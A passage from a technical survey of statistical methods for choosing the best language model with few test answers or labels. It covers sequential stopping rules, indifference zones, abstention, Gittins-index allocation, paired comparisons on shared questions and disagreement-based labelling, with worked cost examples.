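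The true error rate is usually far below δ. After 1,000 answers, the proved threshold requires the leader to be about 4.8 standard errors ahead. If two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear at a given check about once in 750,000 times. The threshold is this strict because the proof has to cover every possible pair of accuracies and an unlimited number of checks. The proof also treats every rival as equally likely to be wrongly chosen, although C and D are very unlikely to be chosen in the running example. The guarantee has to hold even in the hardest case, when the best two models are almost tied. When the true gap is 0.04, a lead that B gains by luck shrinks as more answers come in.

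### Sequential methods for language models

Several papers from 2026 apply sequential stopping to language models, with different guarantees. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts *group sequential testing* from clinical trials. The evaluator decides in advance how many times to check the results, and collects a batch of answers before each check. The cutoff is the same at every check, and is stricter than for a single test so that the total chance of finding a false difference stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock published this design in 1977. With ten checks, the cutoff is about 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96. In likelihood-ratio terms this is a threshold of 3.3, lower than the 5.2 in the running example because it only has to cover ten checks.

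The sequential method was tested on stored results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on six datasets with 14,400 examples in all. It started with 100 examples from each dataset and then added 100 at a time. In 1,000 comparisons between models from the top 50, it usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the two scores differed by more than two points. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it usually needed the whole benchmark. The sequential method distinguished 76% of the pairs, compared with only 55% for a fixed sample of 200 examples per dataset.

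The framework also has rules for stopping when two models are practically equivalent, when a worthwhile improvement has become unlikely, or when a model's score is precise enough. Stopping at a precision of ±2.5 points saved 80% of the examples. Later examples helped less, and going from 8,000 to all 14,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. The overall score weights every dataset equally, so the small, noisy ones limit its precision.

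The guarantee covers one comparison, assumes independent scores and a roughly normal average, and holds only for the planned number of checks. When Arviv and colleagues ranked several models, they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Someone choosing among four models can restore the guarantee by testing each pair with an error rate of δ/3.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a Bayesian rule. Its software, optstop, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The rule starts from a prior, a range of plausible scores, and updates it as answers arrive. Sampling stops when the central range holding 97% of the probability, called a *credible interval*, is narrower than a chosen width, such as 0.05. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. For models that succeed less than 1% of the time, the interval must be five times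 narrower, because even a few successes can matter for safety.

Pilditch tested the rule in nine settings that combined three kinds of score with low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, with ten planned answers per question. He ran every planned trial and recorded where the rule would have stopped. It would have cut between 57% and 97% of the trials, with an average of 73% for right-or-wrong scores and 95% for continuous scores. The score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. Some of the continuous tests would have stopped after fewer than 200 trials, before the model had seen every question. Asking each question ten times also leaves many trials to cut, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner designs.

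This rule guarantees a narrow interval, but the interval may not contain the true score. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Bayesian theory allows stopping at any time because the updated probabilities depend only on the data and the prior, but this doesn't limit the error rate for every possible set of true accuracies. The rule also stops once the intervals are narrow enough, whether or not there is a clear winner. In the running example, intervals 0.05 wide centered on the true values would overlap, running from 0.775 to 0.825 for A and from 0.735 to 0.785 for B.

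Hsu and Shekhar use the results of earlier models to make a confidence sequence for a new model on a fixed benchmark shrink faster. From these results they predict the new model's chance of answering each question correctly, and they use the predictions to place the bets and choose the next question. Poor predictions make the intervals shrink more slowly, but the intervals remain valid because each bet is fair whatever the prediction. One of their two betting methods divides by the probability of choosing a question, so its bets must be small if some questions are very unlikely to be chosen.

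The paper tests the method only on synthetic data, with a benchmark of 500 questions. Its most elaborate ways of choosing questions were not consistently the best, and picking questions uniformly at random was often competitive. The guarantee covers only one model's score. To find the best of four models, the evaluator could run a confidence sequence for each model with error rate δ/4, and stop when the leader's interval no longer overlaps any of the others.

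### Batches, delays and changing models

A confidence sequence is valid at every time, so the evaluator can check it only after each batch without exceeding the stated error rate. The evaluator may then collect up to one batch of answers more than needed. Group sequential testing also works in batches, but the evaluator can't add checks to the planned ones.

Delayed results can cause serious errors. Suppose an agent finishes a task in five minutes when it succeeds and takes twenty minutes when it fails. If the evaluator starts 100 tasks together and checks after ten minutes, every finished task is a success, so the measured success rate is 100%. The evaluator can avoid this error by using results in the order the tasks started, waiting for slow ones, and counting any task that reaches the time limit as a failure.

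The order of the questions also matters, because if a benchmark begins with its easy questions, stopping early tests the models only on those. Pilditch recommends a random order. Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, does not shuffle questions by default.

Companies can update a hosted model in the middle of a test, and Pilditch lists such changes as a threat to the method. The model's average then mixes two versions. The comparison can also be unfair if most of one model's answers come from before the update and most of another's from after it. Evaluators should use a fixed version where the provider offers one. Sampling the remaining models in turn limits the effect of an unannounced change. If the provider announces a change, it is safest to restart the comparison for that model.

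### The winner's reported score

A test that stops when one model looks best tends to stop when that model has, by chance, scored above its true average. With the likelihood-ratio rule, the observed lead at the end depends almost entirely on when the test stops. The table shows A's observed lead over B in the running example, where the true lead is 0.040, the threshold is log((1 + log t)/δ), and B is the last model to be ruled out.

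| Answers from each model at the end | Observed lead |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 2,100 | 0.040 |
| 4,000 | 0.029 |

Early stops exaggerate the lead more than late stops understate it, so the reported lead is too large on average. But Xinkun Nie and colleagues showed in 2018 that adaptive sampling methods which favor high-scoring arms tend to leave the arms' averages too low. A model with an unlucky start gets few further answers, so its low average is corrected less than a lucky model's high one. In 2019 Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo showed that favoring high scores during sampling pushes the averages down, while stopping on a high score and choosing the highest score push them up.

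These biases affect the scores that the evaluator publishes, but not the guarantee about which model is best. One solution is to report the confidence sequence at the stopping time. For A after 2,100 answers, this interval is the average ±0.027. The other is to collect new answers from the winner and report the average of only those, which the selection doesn't bias. With 1,600 new answers, the standard error is 0.01. At 85 cents an answer, this costs $1,360.

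### How long a test can run

The running example typically needs 4,400 answers, but the actual number varies widely. The chance that the test is still running is up to about 9% after 8,800 answers and about 1% after 13,200. If B's true gap were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the test would typically need about 70,000 answers.

Another weakness of successive elimination is that it may never stop if it drops the best model by mistake and the two strongest remaining models are exactly tied. Most tests finish quickly, and the probability of dropping the best model is at most δ, but even a small chance of never stopping makes the expected number of answers infinite.

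An evaluator can set a maximum number of answers. The error rate stays below δ if the evaluator names no winner at that point, but not if they pick the current leader. The confidence sequence still gives a range for the difference between the models. If A leads B by 0.03 after 2,000 answers from each, the 95% interval runs from about −0.008 to 0.068, so B is unlikely to be better than A by more than 0.8 percentage points.

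## When the top models are nearly equal

If B's true accuracy in the running example were 0.79 instead of 0.76, one point behind A, the lower bound for the two models would be about 34,000 answers instead of 2,120. At 85 cents per answer, the 34,000 answers would cost about $29,000.

If A and B are exactly equal, a δ-correct procedure will probably never stop. With δ = 0.05, the procedure could name A at most 5% of the time if B were ahead by a tiny amount. Within any fixed number of answers, a tiny enough lead gives almost the same results as a tie, so the procedure can also name A at most 5% of the time in a tie. The same argument applies to B, so the procedure stops at most 10% of the time.

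Near ties are common enough to dominate the average number of samples needed. If two models' accuracies vary independently around the same value with a standard deviation of five points, they are within one point of each other about 11% of the time. Halving a small gap makes it half as likely but quadruples the samples needed to resolve it. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (Jang, Komiyama and Yamazaki, 2024) proves that the expected number of samples, averaged over a normal distribution of true scores, is infinite for every δ-correct procedure.

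### Five ways out

An evaluator can avoid this cost by asking for less. The table compares five ways of doing so, with an error rate of 5%.

| Remedy | Promise | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference zone | Names the best model if it leads by at least a chosen margin | With a smaller lead, it may name another model |
| ε-best model | Names a model within ε of the best | Makes no assumption about the lead, but doesn't show which of two close models is better |
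| Set of models | Returns a set that contains the best model | Makes no assumption about the lead, but the set may contain every model |
| Abstaining | Limits how often it names a wrong model and how often it names none | If near ties are more common than the evaluator assumed, both limits can fail |
| Known number of tied models | Names one of the tied best models | If the models are not really tied, it may name a weaker one |

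### The indifference zone and ε-best models

*A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (Bechhofer, 1954) introduced a procedure whose indifference zone covers every lead smaller than the margin. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) explains that a test of fixed size needs such a margin because its chance of naming A changes smoothly with the true scores. That chance can't jump from 5% when B is barely ahead to 95% when A is barely ahead.

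An ε-best rule promises a model within ε of the best, whatever the true scores are. This is at least as strong as the indifference-zone promise with the same margin, because a model that leads by more than ε is the only ε-best one. For Bechhofer's own procedure, the two promises are nearly equivalent. Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, proved that Bechhofer's promise can be strengthened without lowering the probability of a correct decision. The procedure can name a model far behind the best only if that model's average beats the best model's average, which equal samples already make unlikely. An adaptive procedure may sample the models unequally, so it needs its own proof.

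With two models and ε = 0.02, collecting 2,165 answers from each and choosing the model with the higher average gives an ε-best model with 95% probability. A sequential version uses the previous section's confidence sequence for differences and stops once the lower limit for the leader's advantage is above −ε. The table shows how many answers each rule needs in total across both models, if the averages stay close to their true values.

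| True gap | Sequential, must find the best | Sequential, ε = 0.02 | Fixed size, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3,700 | 1,760 | 4,330 |
| 0.01 | 69,400 | 6,600 | 4,330 |
| 0 | probably never stops | at most 15,400 | 4,330 |

The sequential rule needs fewer answers than the fixed-size test when the gap between models is large, but more when the models are nearly equal. The fixed-size test is therefore worth considering for an evaluator who already expects a near tie. Halving ε to 0.01 would raise the number of answers the fixed-size test needs to about 17,300.

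A margin in percentage points does not always suit right-or-wrong scores. Going from 50% to 51% hardly changes the number of errors, but going from 98% to 99% halves it. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (2026) recommends setting the margin as an odds ratio, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. With a ratio of 1.2, a model has to reach 54.5% to count as better than one at 50%, and 91.5% to count as better than one at 90%. The margin can also be a ratio of success rates, but by that measure going from 50% to 51% is a bigger improvement than going from 98% to 99%.

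### Several correct answers

If A and B are both within ε of the best, either is a correct answer, which changes how a procedure should sample. Degenne and Koolen (2019) proved in *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* that, for very small δ, the minimum number of samples depends on the correct answer that is easiest to confirm. To reach this minimum, a procedure has to choose one such answer and stick with it.

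Suppose ten models are exactly tied. Showing that one of them is ε-best takes the fewest answers when that model gives 25% of them and the other nine give 8.3% each, as the balance condition requires. Ordinary Track-and-Stop keeps switching which model it tries to confirm, because the models' averages keep changing order. Its shares drift towards an equal split, which takes 25% more answers. Degenne and Koolen's Sticky Track-and-Stop instead lists the models in a fixed order and tries to confirm the first one that the results haven't ruled out.

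*Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (Truong, 2025) studies the case where the evaluator knows how many models are tied for first. This could happen if two names in a provider's catalogue lead to the same model. The procedure looks for a group of that size that is clearly ahead of the rest and picks a member at random. It can stop because it never has to separate the tied models. But if an evaluator wrongly assumed that two of the four models in the original example were tied for first, the procedure would tend to settle on A and B and name B about half the time, although B is four points worse.

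### Returning a set, or no model at all

Milton and Rizvi trace the idea of returning a set of options to Gupta's work in 1956 and contrast it with Bechhofer's approach. Gupta's rule keeps every option whose average is close enough to the highest. With 800 answers from each of four models, it keeps every model within about 4.1 points of the top average. If B is one point behind A, both will almost always stay in the set, and the evaluator can choose between them by price or speed. Successive elimination with confidence sequences also gives such a set at any time, because the models it has not yet dropped include the best one with probability at least 1 − δ.

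The evaluator can also stop without naming a model. One way is to set a maximum number of answers, but this doesn't limit how often the test ends without a winner. Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, set two limits, δ on the probability of naming a wrong model and α on the probability of abstaining. If both limits must hold for every possible set of true scores and δ is very small, abstaining saves only a fraction α of the answers, or about 10% when α is 10%. The best strategy is then to abstain at random with probability α before the test starts, and otherwise to run an ordinary procedure.

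The saving is much larger if the limits only have to hold on average over a prior for the true scores. The procedure can then use its whole allowance on near ties. In the example with a standard deviation of five points, an allowance of 10% covers roughly all gaps below 0.9 points. Huang and colleagues proved that the expected number of samples grows in proportion to

(1/(α + δ)) × (1 + log((α + δ)/δ)).

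Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies this quantity by 10 without abstention, but raises it by only about 80% with α at 0.1. Their procedure, Screen-and-Confirm, first tests all the arms equally, with increasing precision, until one is clearly ahead. It then estimates how many samples a reliable decision would take. If the estimate is low enough, it collects a new batch to confirm the leader. Otherwise it usually abstains.

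With a fixed budget, allowing abstention makes an even bigger difference. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) shows that if the procedure must always name an arm, the average error probability falls no faster than one over the square root of the budget, so halving the error takes at least four times the samples. With any positive abstention allowance, the error falls exponentially. This result also depends on averaging over a prior.

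To show that two models are within ε of each other, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie between −ε and ε. Abstaining is not evidence that they are equal. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a different task, in which one model answers the same question several times and the system takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method used 22.3% fewer samples than always drawing eight, but refused to answer 18.8% of the questions. The paper describes a refusal as a statement about the rule and its budget, not about the question.

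### The best on a benchmark and the best in general

How hard it is to separate two nearly equal models depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 questions and only the scores on those questions matter. Running A and B on all of them takes 4,000 answers, or about $3,400, and shows which model scored higher, however small the gap, or that they tied. If a model's answers vary from run to run, this gives the score of only one run, and estimating its average score requires repeated answers to each question.

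The same 4,000 answers aren't enough to tell which model is better on all questions of that kind. If A's true accuracy is 0.80 and B's is 0.79, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, and B will outscore A about 21% of the time when each model answers 2,000 random questions. Using the same questions for both models can reduce this chance, as the next section explains, but doesn't remove it.

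Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, distinguish a model's benchmark score from its accuracy on the wider population of questions. Uncertainty about the benchmark score falls to zero as the model answers the remaining questions. Under their general assumptions, however, the standard deviation of its accuracy on the wider population is still about 1.1 points after all 2,000 questions. A company that wants to use the model on its customers' questions cares about that wider accuracy.

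### Whether the exact best is worth finding

All of these remedies still aim to control the error rate. One objection is that this is the wrong aim, because a wrong choice between nearly equal models does little harm. If B is one point worse than A, choosing B adds one wrong answer in a hundred. Choosing D instead of A adds twenty, but a δ-correct procedure counts either choice as one error.

The alternative from decision theory is to compare the expected loss from choosing now with the cost of further testing. Suppose A leads B by one point after 800 answers from each, and the evaluator had no reason to favor either model beforehand. The probability that B is better is about 31%, far too high for a test at the 5% level to declare A better. But if B is better, it is probably better by only a little, so the expected loss from choosing A is 0.4 points.

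The importance of that loss depends on how much the company will use the model. With 100,000 customer questions and a cost of $1 for each wrong answer, the expected loss is about $400. Perfect information about the two models would therefore be worth at most about $400, which would buy about 470 more test answers. Those would still leave much of the uncertainty, so the evaluator should stop and choose A. With 100 million questions, the expected loss is about $400,000, and further testing is clearly worth paying for.

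### Choosing what to test with a Gittins index

With many models, the evaluator also has to decide which one to test next. John Gittins developed an index for problems of this kind in the 1970s. Xie and colleagues applied it to language models in a method called GittinsEval, which gives each model a number that depends only on that model's results, the cost of testing it and the remaining questions.

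To compute the index, suppose the evaluator can either test this model further or take an alternative whose accuracy is known. Further testing is worth the money only if that accuracy is low enough. The index is the lowest accuracy of the alternative at which the evaluator should stop testing.

Suppose a model's estimated accuracy is 78% and only one batch of questions remains. The batch will probably move the estimate up or down by about two percentage points, and its price is equivalent to 0.1 points of accuracy. The model's index is then about 80.5%, so the last batch is worth buying if the best alternative is below that. If the batch cost four times as much, the index would fall to about 79%.

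With many batches left, the evaluator has to work backwards from the last one, since each result affects whether the next batch is worth running. Xie and colleagues simplify this by treating the batch averages as normally distributed with a fixed noise level. Each model's index is then its estimated accuracy plus an adjustment that doesn't depend on the estimate, so the evaluator can compute all the adjustments before the test begins.

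GittinsEval repeatedly tests the model with the highest index, and stops when the model with the highest index has answered the whole benchmark. When A and B are nearly tied, it finishes testing one of them and stops once the other's remaining questions are no longer expected to be worth asking. Xie and colleagues proved that the exact version of this rule is optimal under their assumptions, if the evaluator may only choose a fully tested model.

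An evaluator may need to choose earlier. GittinsEval then recommends the model whose estimated score minus one standard deviation is highest, which favors models with more evidence. In one run on GSM8K, the recommendation changed 38 times under this rule, compared with 139 times when GittinsEval recommended the model with the highest estimate. The proof of optimality doesn't cover these early recommendations.

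The experiments used stored answers, mostly from older models. GSM8K had 122 combinations of model and settings, and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, had 103, with 1,000 questions each. AlpacaEval, which scores how well models follow instructions, had 152 models and 805 instructions. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, had 1,500 combinations of model and prompt for each subject. GittinsEval often reached a simple regret close to zero after using 1% to 2% of the budget needed to test everything, and its stopping rule usually ended the test at 1% to 10%.

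On the first three benchmarks, it generally matched or beat UCB-E and similar bandit methods at low budgets. But a simpler Bayesian bandit method did about as well on GSM8K and PIQA when all answers cost the same. Its advantage over the bandit methods was larger on MMLU. Bayesian optimization methods, which predict the scores of untested configurations from those of similar ones, sometimes did better on MMLU subjects with few questions.

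The rule stopped early because, with equally priced models, it was set to count each answer as a loss of 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, even certainty about a one-point gap would justify at most 100 answers, so the rule does little testing to separate nearly equal models. Xie and colleagues leave open how to choose this rate and the prior.

### The case for a guarantee without a prior

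A Bayesian rule's error guarantee depends on its prior. Jang and colleagues point out that a δ-correct procedure has an average error rate of at most δ under every prior, but a procedure that meets that limit under one prior need not be δ-correct. A rule with a 5% average error rate may be wrong almost half the time on near ties if it is rarely wrong on easy cases. Someone who has already narrowed the field to a few strong models will encounter near ties more often than a prior based on all models implies.

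The prior also affected GittinsEval's results. Its general prior has a mean accuracy of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. A version with priors fitted to each benchmark's difficulty usually had lower regret, most clearly on hard MMLU subjects. But Xie and colleagues chose those priors using average scores from the same stored answers, and an evaluator testing new models would not have those scores. They also state that their optimality result is not guaranteed to hold for an arbitrary set of scores.

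The evaluator may not know how much an error matters either. A published comparison has many readers, and a one-point difference can be worth nothing to one and millions of dollars to another. A stated error rate means the same to all of them. An ε-best rule is a compromise, because it needs no prior and limits the loss to ε with a known probability.

An evaluator can also weigh losses without a prior by planning for the worst case, as Adusumilli's policy does. If the evaluator collects equal numbers of answers from two models and picks the one with the higher average, the expected loss is at most 0.17 times the standard error of the difference, whatever the true accuracies are. With 800 answers from each model, that is at most 0.34 points.

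If the chosen model will answer 100,000 customer questions, each error costs $1 and each test answer costs 85 cents, the fixed-size plan with the lowest worst-case total cost uses about 200 test answers from each model. For 100 million questions, it uses about 20,000 from each. Either plan can still pick the worse of two nearly equal models almost half the time, so neither supports a public claim that one model is better.

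## Running every model on the same questions

The calculations so far treat every answer as independent, as if each model got its own random questions. But most evaluators give all the models the same questions. The models all tend to do badly on a very hard or badly worded question and better on an easy one, so their scores rise and fall together. A *paired comparison* removes much of this shared variation by using the difference between two models' scores on each question. In the running example, it needs only about a third as many questions.

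### The variance of a paired difference

Let X_A and X_B be the scores of A and B on a random question, each either 1 or 0. The average of X_A − X_B over many questions estimates the gap, and the variance of one difference is

Var(X_A − X_B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 Cov(X_A, X_B).

The covariance measures how strongly the two scores move together. If the models answer separate random questions, the covariance is zero and the variance of the score difference is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, using the example's rounded noise values.

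Now suppose both models answer the same questions, and A alone is right on 8% of them and B alone on 4%.

| Outcome | Overlapping models | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 60.8% |
| Only A right | 8% | 19.2% |
| Only B right | 4% | 15.2% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 4.8% |

In both columns, A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 76%. In the first column, A's score minus B's is 1 on 8% of questions, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest. This difference has a mean of 0.04 and a mean square of 0.12, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.04² ≈ 0.118. In general, if A alone is right on a share a of the questions and B alone on a share b, the variance is a + b − (a − b)².

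The number of questions needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. A fixed-size test with a 5% error rate at a gap of 0.04 needed 541 answers from each model with separate questions, but needs about 200 with shared questions. The table shows how this reduction depends on the overlap. It uses B's exact noise, which makes the variance for independent answers 0.342.

| Only A right | Only B right | Variance of the difference | Questions needed, compared with independent answers |
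|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.058 | 17% |
| 8% | 4% | 0.118 | 35% |
| 12% | 8% | 0.198 | 58% |
| 19.2% | 15.2% | 0.342 | 100% |
| 24% | 20% | 0.438 | 128% |

In the last row, the two models never fail on the same question, so sharing questions makes the comparison harder. This could happen if one model were good at law and bad at programming, and the other were good at programming and bad at law. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gives the general rule for comparing two prompts with scores between 0 and 1. With the same number of answers from each prompt, sharing questions lowers the variance if the covariance is positive, leaves it unchanged if the covariance is zero, and can raise it if the covariance is negative.

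Pairing removes only the variation that comes from the questions. If A had an 80% chance of success on every question and B a 76% chance, their scores on a shared question would be independent, and pairing would not help. It helps most when a model nearly always gets the same questions right on repeated runs.

Pairing also makes a benchmark more reliable for comparing models' accuracy on the wider pool of questions. Suppose A's accuracy on that pool is 0.80 and B's is 0.79. If each model answers a separate set of 2,000 questions, B outscores A about 21% of the time. If both answer the same 2,000 questions, and A alone is right on 6% of questions and B alone on 5%, B outscores A about 9% of the time.

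### A lower minimum

The earlier lower bound for A and B, about 2,270 answers with the exact noise, assumes independent answers, so a paired test can use fewer. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, provide no evidence about which is better. Of the other 12%, A is right on two thirds and B on the other third. In the alternative that is hardest to rule out, each model is right on half of them. The KL divergence between those two possibilities is 0.0566, so the average evidence per question is 0.12 × 0.0566 = 0.0068. A δ-correct procedure with δ = 0.05 therefore needs at least 2.65/0.0068 = 390 shared questions, or 780 answers.

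For the top two agents on GAIA, the minimum with independent answers was 132,000. If one agent were right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, the paired minimum would be about 29,000, which would still cost about $69,000 at the prices of the original runs.

Some of the earlier stopping rules work unchanged with shared questions. Separation of intervals remains valid because it adds up the error rates of the individual models' intervals, which doesn't require independence. The likelihood-ratio rule and the elimination rule with a fixed noise level assume independent answers. They are usually too cautious when the models tend to fail on the same questions, and they can exceed the stated error rate when the covariance is negative.

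Models can share questions most easily when each has answered the same number, as in successive elimination. LUCB and Track-and-Stop give some models far more questions than others, but an evaluator can still maximize the number of shared questions by having every model work through the same randomly ordered list. If A has answered 800 questions and C has answered 100, both have answered the first 100.

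### Synchronized Successive Rejects

Successive Rejects is a fixed-budget method that Jean-Yves Audibert, Sébastien Bubeck and Rémi Munos published in 2010. It divides the budget into one phase fewer than the number of models. In each phase all the remaining models answer the same number of questions, and at the end the method drops the one with the lowest average. With K models and a budget of T answers, the total number of answers that each remaining model has given by the end of phase k is about

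(T − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)), where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

For the four models in the running example, L is 1.583. With a budget of about 1,900 answers, all four models each answer 300 questions and the worst drops out. The other three each answer 100 more, and the worst of them drops out. The last two each answer another 200, and the one with the higher average wins.

Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026) added paired comparisons to this method in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*. In Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), the models in each phase all answer the same questions. The method has no settings to tune, and they proved that its performance guarantee improves as the models become more similar.

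In the running example, almost all the risk comes from the last phase, when A and B have each answered 600 questions. If the two models answered separate questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.024, and B would win about 4.7% of the time. With shared questions and the overlap above, the standard error is 0.014, and B wins about 0.2% of the time. Alternatively, the evaluator could use shared questions to keep the 4.7% error rate and reduce the budget to about 660 answers.

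Lyu and colleagues tested SySRs on 15 standard benchmarks. It had a lower average error rate than every method they compared it with, and it needed the smallest worst-case budget to identify the best model reliably. According to the summary that accompanies *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, the method reduces costs by up to a factor of three, which is about what the variance calculation predicts for models that overlap as much as A and B.

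In tests by Xie and colleagues, GittinsEval generally matched or beat bandit methods including SySRs at low budgets. SySRs also ignores price differences between models.

The division into phases can also be improved. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) examines how fast the error probability falls when scores are normally distributed, in the worst case among problems with the same sum of inverse squared gaps. With many arms, the original schedule achieves about a quarter of the best possible rate. A schedule with better elimination points achieves at least 11/12 of it for any number of arms. The result is for the classical method, but an evaluator can also use a different schedule with shared questions.

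### When one label scores every model

Sometimes the expensive part of an evaluation is finding the correct answer. A company choosing a model to sort customer requests can collect the models' predictions for a few cents, but someone has to read each request to determine the right category. The company can then use that label to score every model's prediction for the request.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, studied this case with BANKING77, a dataset of bank customers' requests sorted into 77 categories. They used 385 requests, five from each category, and four configurations, each pairing one of two models (Fable and Astra) with one of two prompts. One prompt asked for the category directly, and the other was designed to resolve ambiguous requests.

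| Configuration | Accuracy on the 385 requests |
|---|---|
| Astra, direct | 94.81% |
| Astra, disambiguation | 91.43% |
| Fable, disambiguation | 86.75% |
| Fable, direct | 85.97% |

All four configurations made the same prediction on 338 requests. On each of these, they are either all right or all wrong, so the label can't change the difference in accuracy between any two of them. Ranking the configurations requires labels for only the remaining 47 requests.

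Ao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing requests to label. Each stopped once it could certify a configuration as within a chosen margin of the best, with a 5% error rate. The table gives the average over 400 repetitions with a margin of one percentage point. Each label costs 1 unit, and the total includes 15.4 units for generating the 1,540 predictions.

| Method | Labels | Total cost |
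|---|---|---|
| Uniform: random requests from all 385 | 222 | 237 |
| Disagreement: random requests from the 47 | 28 | 43 |
| Adaptive: groups within the 47 | 24 | 39 |

Uniform sampling needs eight times as many labels as disagreement sampling because most of them go to requests on which the models agree, and those labels don't help compare the models. Of 222 randomly chosen requests, about 27 fall among the 47 disagreements, which is nearly the number that disagreement sampling needs. The adaptive method groups the 47 requests by the predictions and the models' confidence, then labels requests from the groups that should narrow the undecided comparisons the most. It needs four fewer labels than disagreement sampling. Every run ended with a configuration within the margin.

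The certificate covers only these 385 requests. Astra's direct prompt got 13 more of them right than its disambiguation prompt. The two prompts can differ only on the 47 requests, so this lead is at least 1.9 standard errors. This is fairly strong evidence that the direct prompt is also better on future requests, but it is weaker than the certificate for this set.

Disagreement sampling needs fewer labels but just as many model answers, because the evaluator has to collect every prediction to find the disagreements. It suits evaluations where models are cheap to run and labels are expensive. It would save little when agents cost several dollars a question and an answer key already exists.

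In the running example, comparing A and B requires labels only on questions where their answers differ. Exactly one model is right on 12% of the questions, and both are wrong with different answers on at most 16%. The other 72% to 88% of questions can go unlabeled without changing the estimated gap.

### Why sharing a label lowers the cost

Scoring several models with the same label makes the differences between them less noisy, and the evaluator pays for the label only once. Ao and colleagues isolated the second benefit with an example in which the two configurations' results are independent, so pairing doesn't reduce the noise.

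Let c_F be the cost of one output, c_Y the cost of one label, and h the evidence that one scored output provides. The evaluator has to rule out two alternatives, one in which the first configuration's accuracy is different and one in which the second's is. Each alternative requires 1/h scored outputs from the configuration concerned for each unit of evidence. With separate cases, every output needs its own label, and the cost is 2(c_F + c_Y)/h. If both configurations run on the same cases, it is (2c_F + c_Y)/h. The saving as a fraction of the original cost is

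c_Y / (2(c_F + c_Y)).

This saving approaches one half as labels become more expensive relative to outputs. It is 48% when an output costs one cent and a label costs 20 cents. With four configurations at the same prices, the saving is 71%.

The same theorem shows that looking at the outputs before deciding whether to label a case can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and a label on the first kind is strong evidence against one alternative, while a label on the second is weak evidence against the other. An evaluator who can't tell them apart must label both kinds at the same rate, and needs 2 labels for each unit of evidence. An evaluator who can tell them apart from the outputs can label every case of the second kind and a tenth of the first, and needs only 1.1.

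Ao and colleagues also simulated a complete fixed-confidence test with δ = 0.05. The three configurations had accuracies of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.54. Each output cost 1 unit and each label cost 10. In one version the configurations' results were independent. In the other, a single random number determined all three results 60% of the time, so the configurations tended to succeed and fail together. The table gives the average cost over 1,000 runs.

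| Plan | Independent results | Related results |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration per case | 5,145 | 5,176 |
| All three on every case | 4,316 | 2,245 |
| Procedure chooses which configurations to run | 4,585 | 2,287 |
| Same, but decides on labels before seeing outputs | 5,312 | 2,517 |

Running all three configurations on every case saved 16% when the results were independent and 57% when they were related, so most of the saving came from pairing. Every plan selected a wrong configuration in fewer than 5% of runs.

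The procedure that chooses which configurations to run reaches the lowest possible cost as δ goes to 0, but at δ = 0.05 it cost slightly more than always running all three, so running every remaining model on every case is a good default at this error rate.

A label can score several outputs only if it describes the case itself, such as the correct category or the answer to a mathematics problem. If a person has to judge whether a particular reply was polite, that judgment applies to only one output. The next section covers judgments of this kind.

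### Labelling the questions that separate the leading models

Some disagreements between models are more useful to label than others. If only model D differs from the others on a question, and D has almost no chance of being the best, labeling that question reveals little about which model is best. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SELECT-LLM, a method that takes this into account. It starts with all the models' answers to a pool of questions and gives each model an equal probability of being the best. It then chooses one question at a time to label.

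For each unlabelled question, the method computes

Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ Pₖ s(j, k),

where Pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best and s(j, k) is the similarity of the two models' answers. It labels the question with the lowest total, since that is where the likeliest candidates disagree most. Each model's probability then goes up or down depending on how similar its answer is to the correct one.

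Suppose the probabilities are 45% for A, 45% for B, 8% for C and 2% for D, and the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The total is 0.96 on a question where only D's answer is different, and 0.50 on a question where A and C give one answer and B and D another, so the method labels the second question first.

Similarity can also be measured by shared wording, so the method works for summaries and translations. A setting controls how strongly each label changes the probabilities. Durmazkeser and colleagues choose this setting without any labels, using the average similarity between a model's answers and the other models' answers as a rough stand-in for its score.

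In tests on stored answers from 156 models across 23 datasets, SELECT-LLM needed fewer labels than the best competing method on every dataset, by up to 81.8%. It needed up to 84.8% fewer labels to find a model close to the best.

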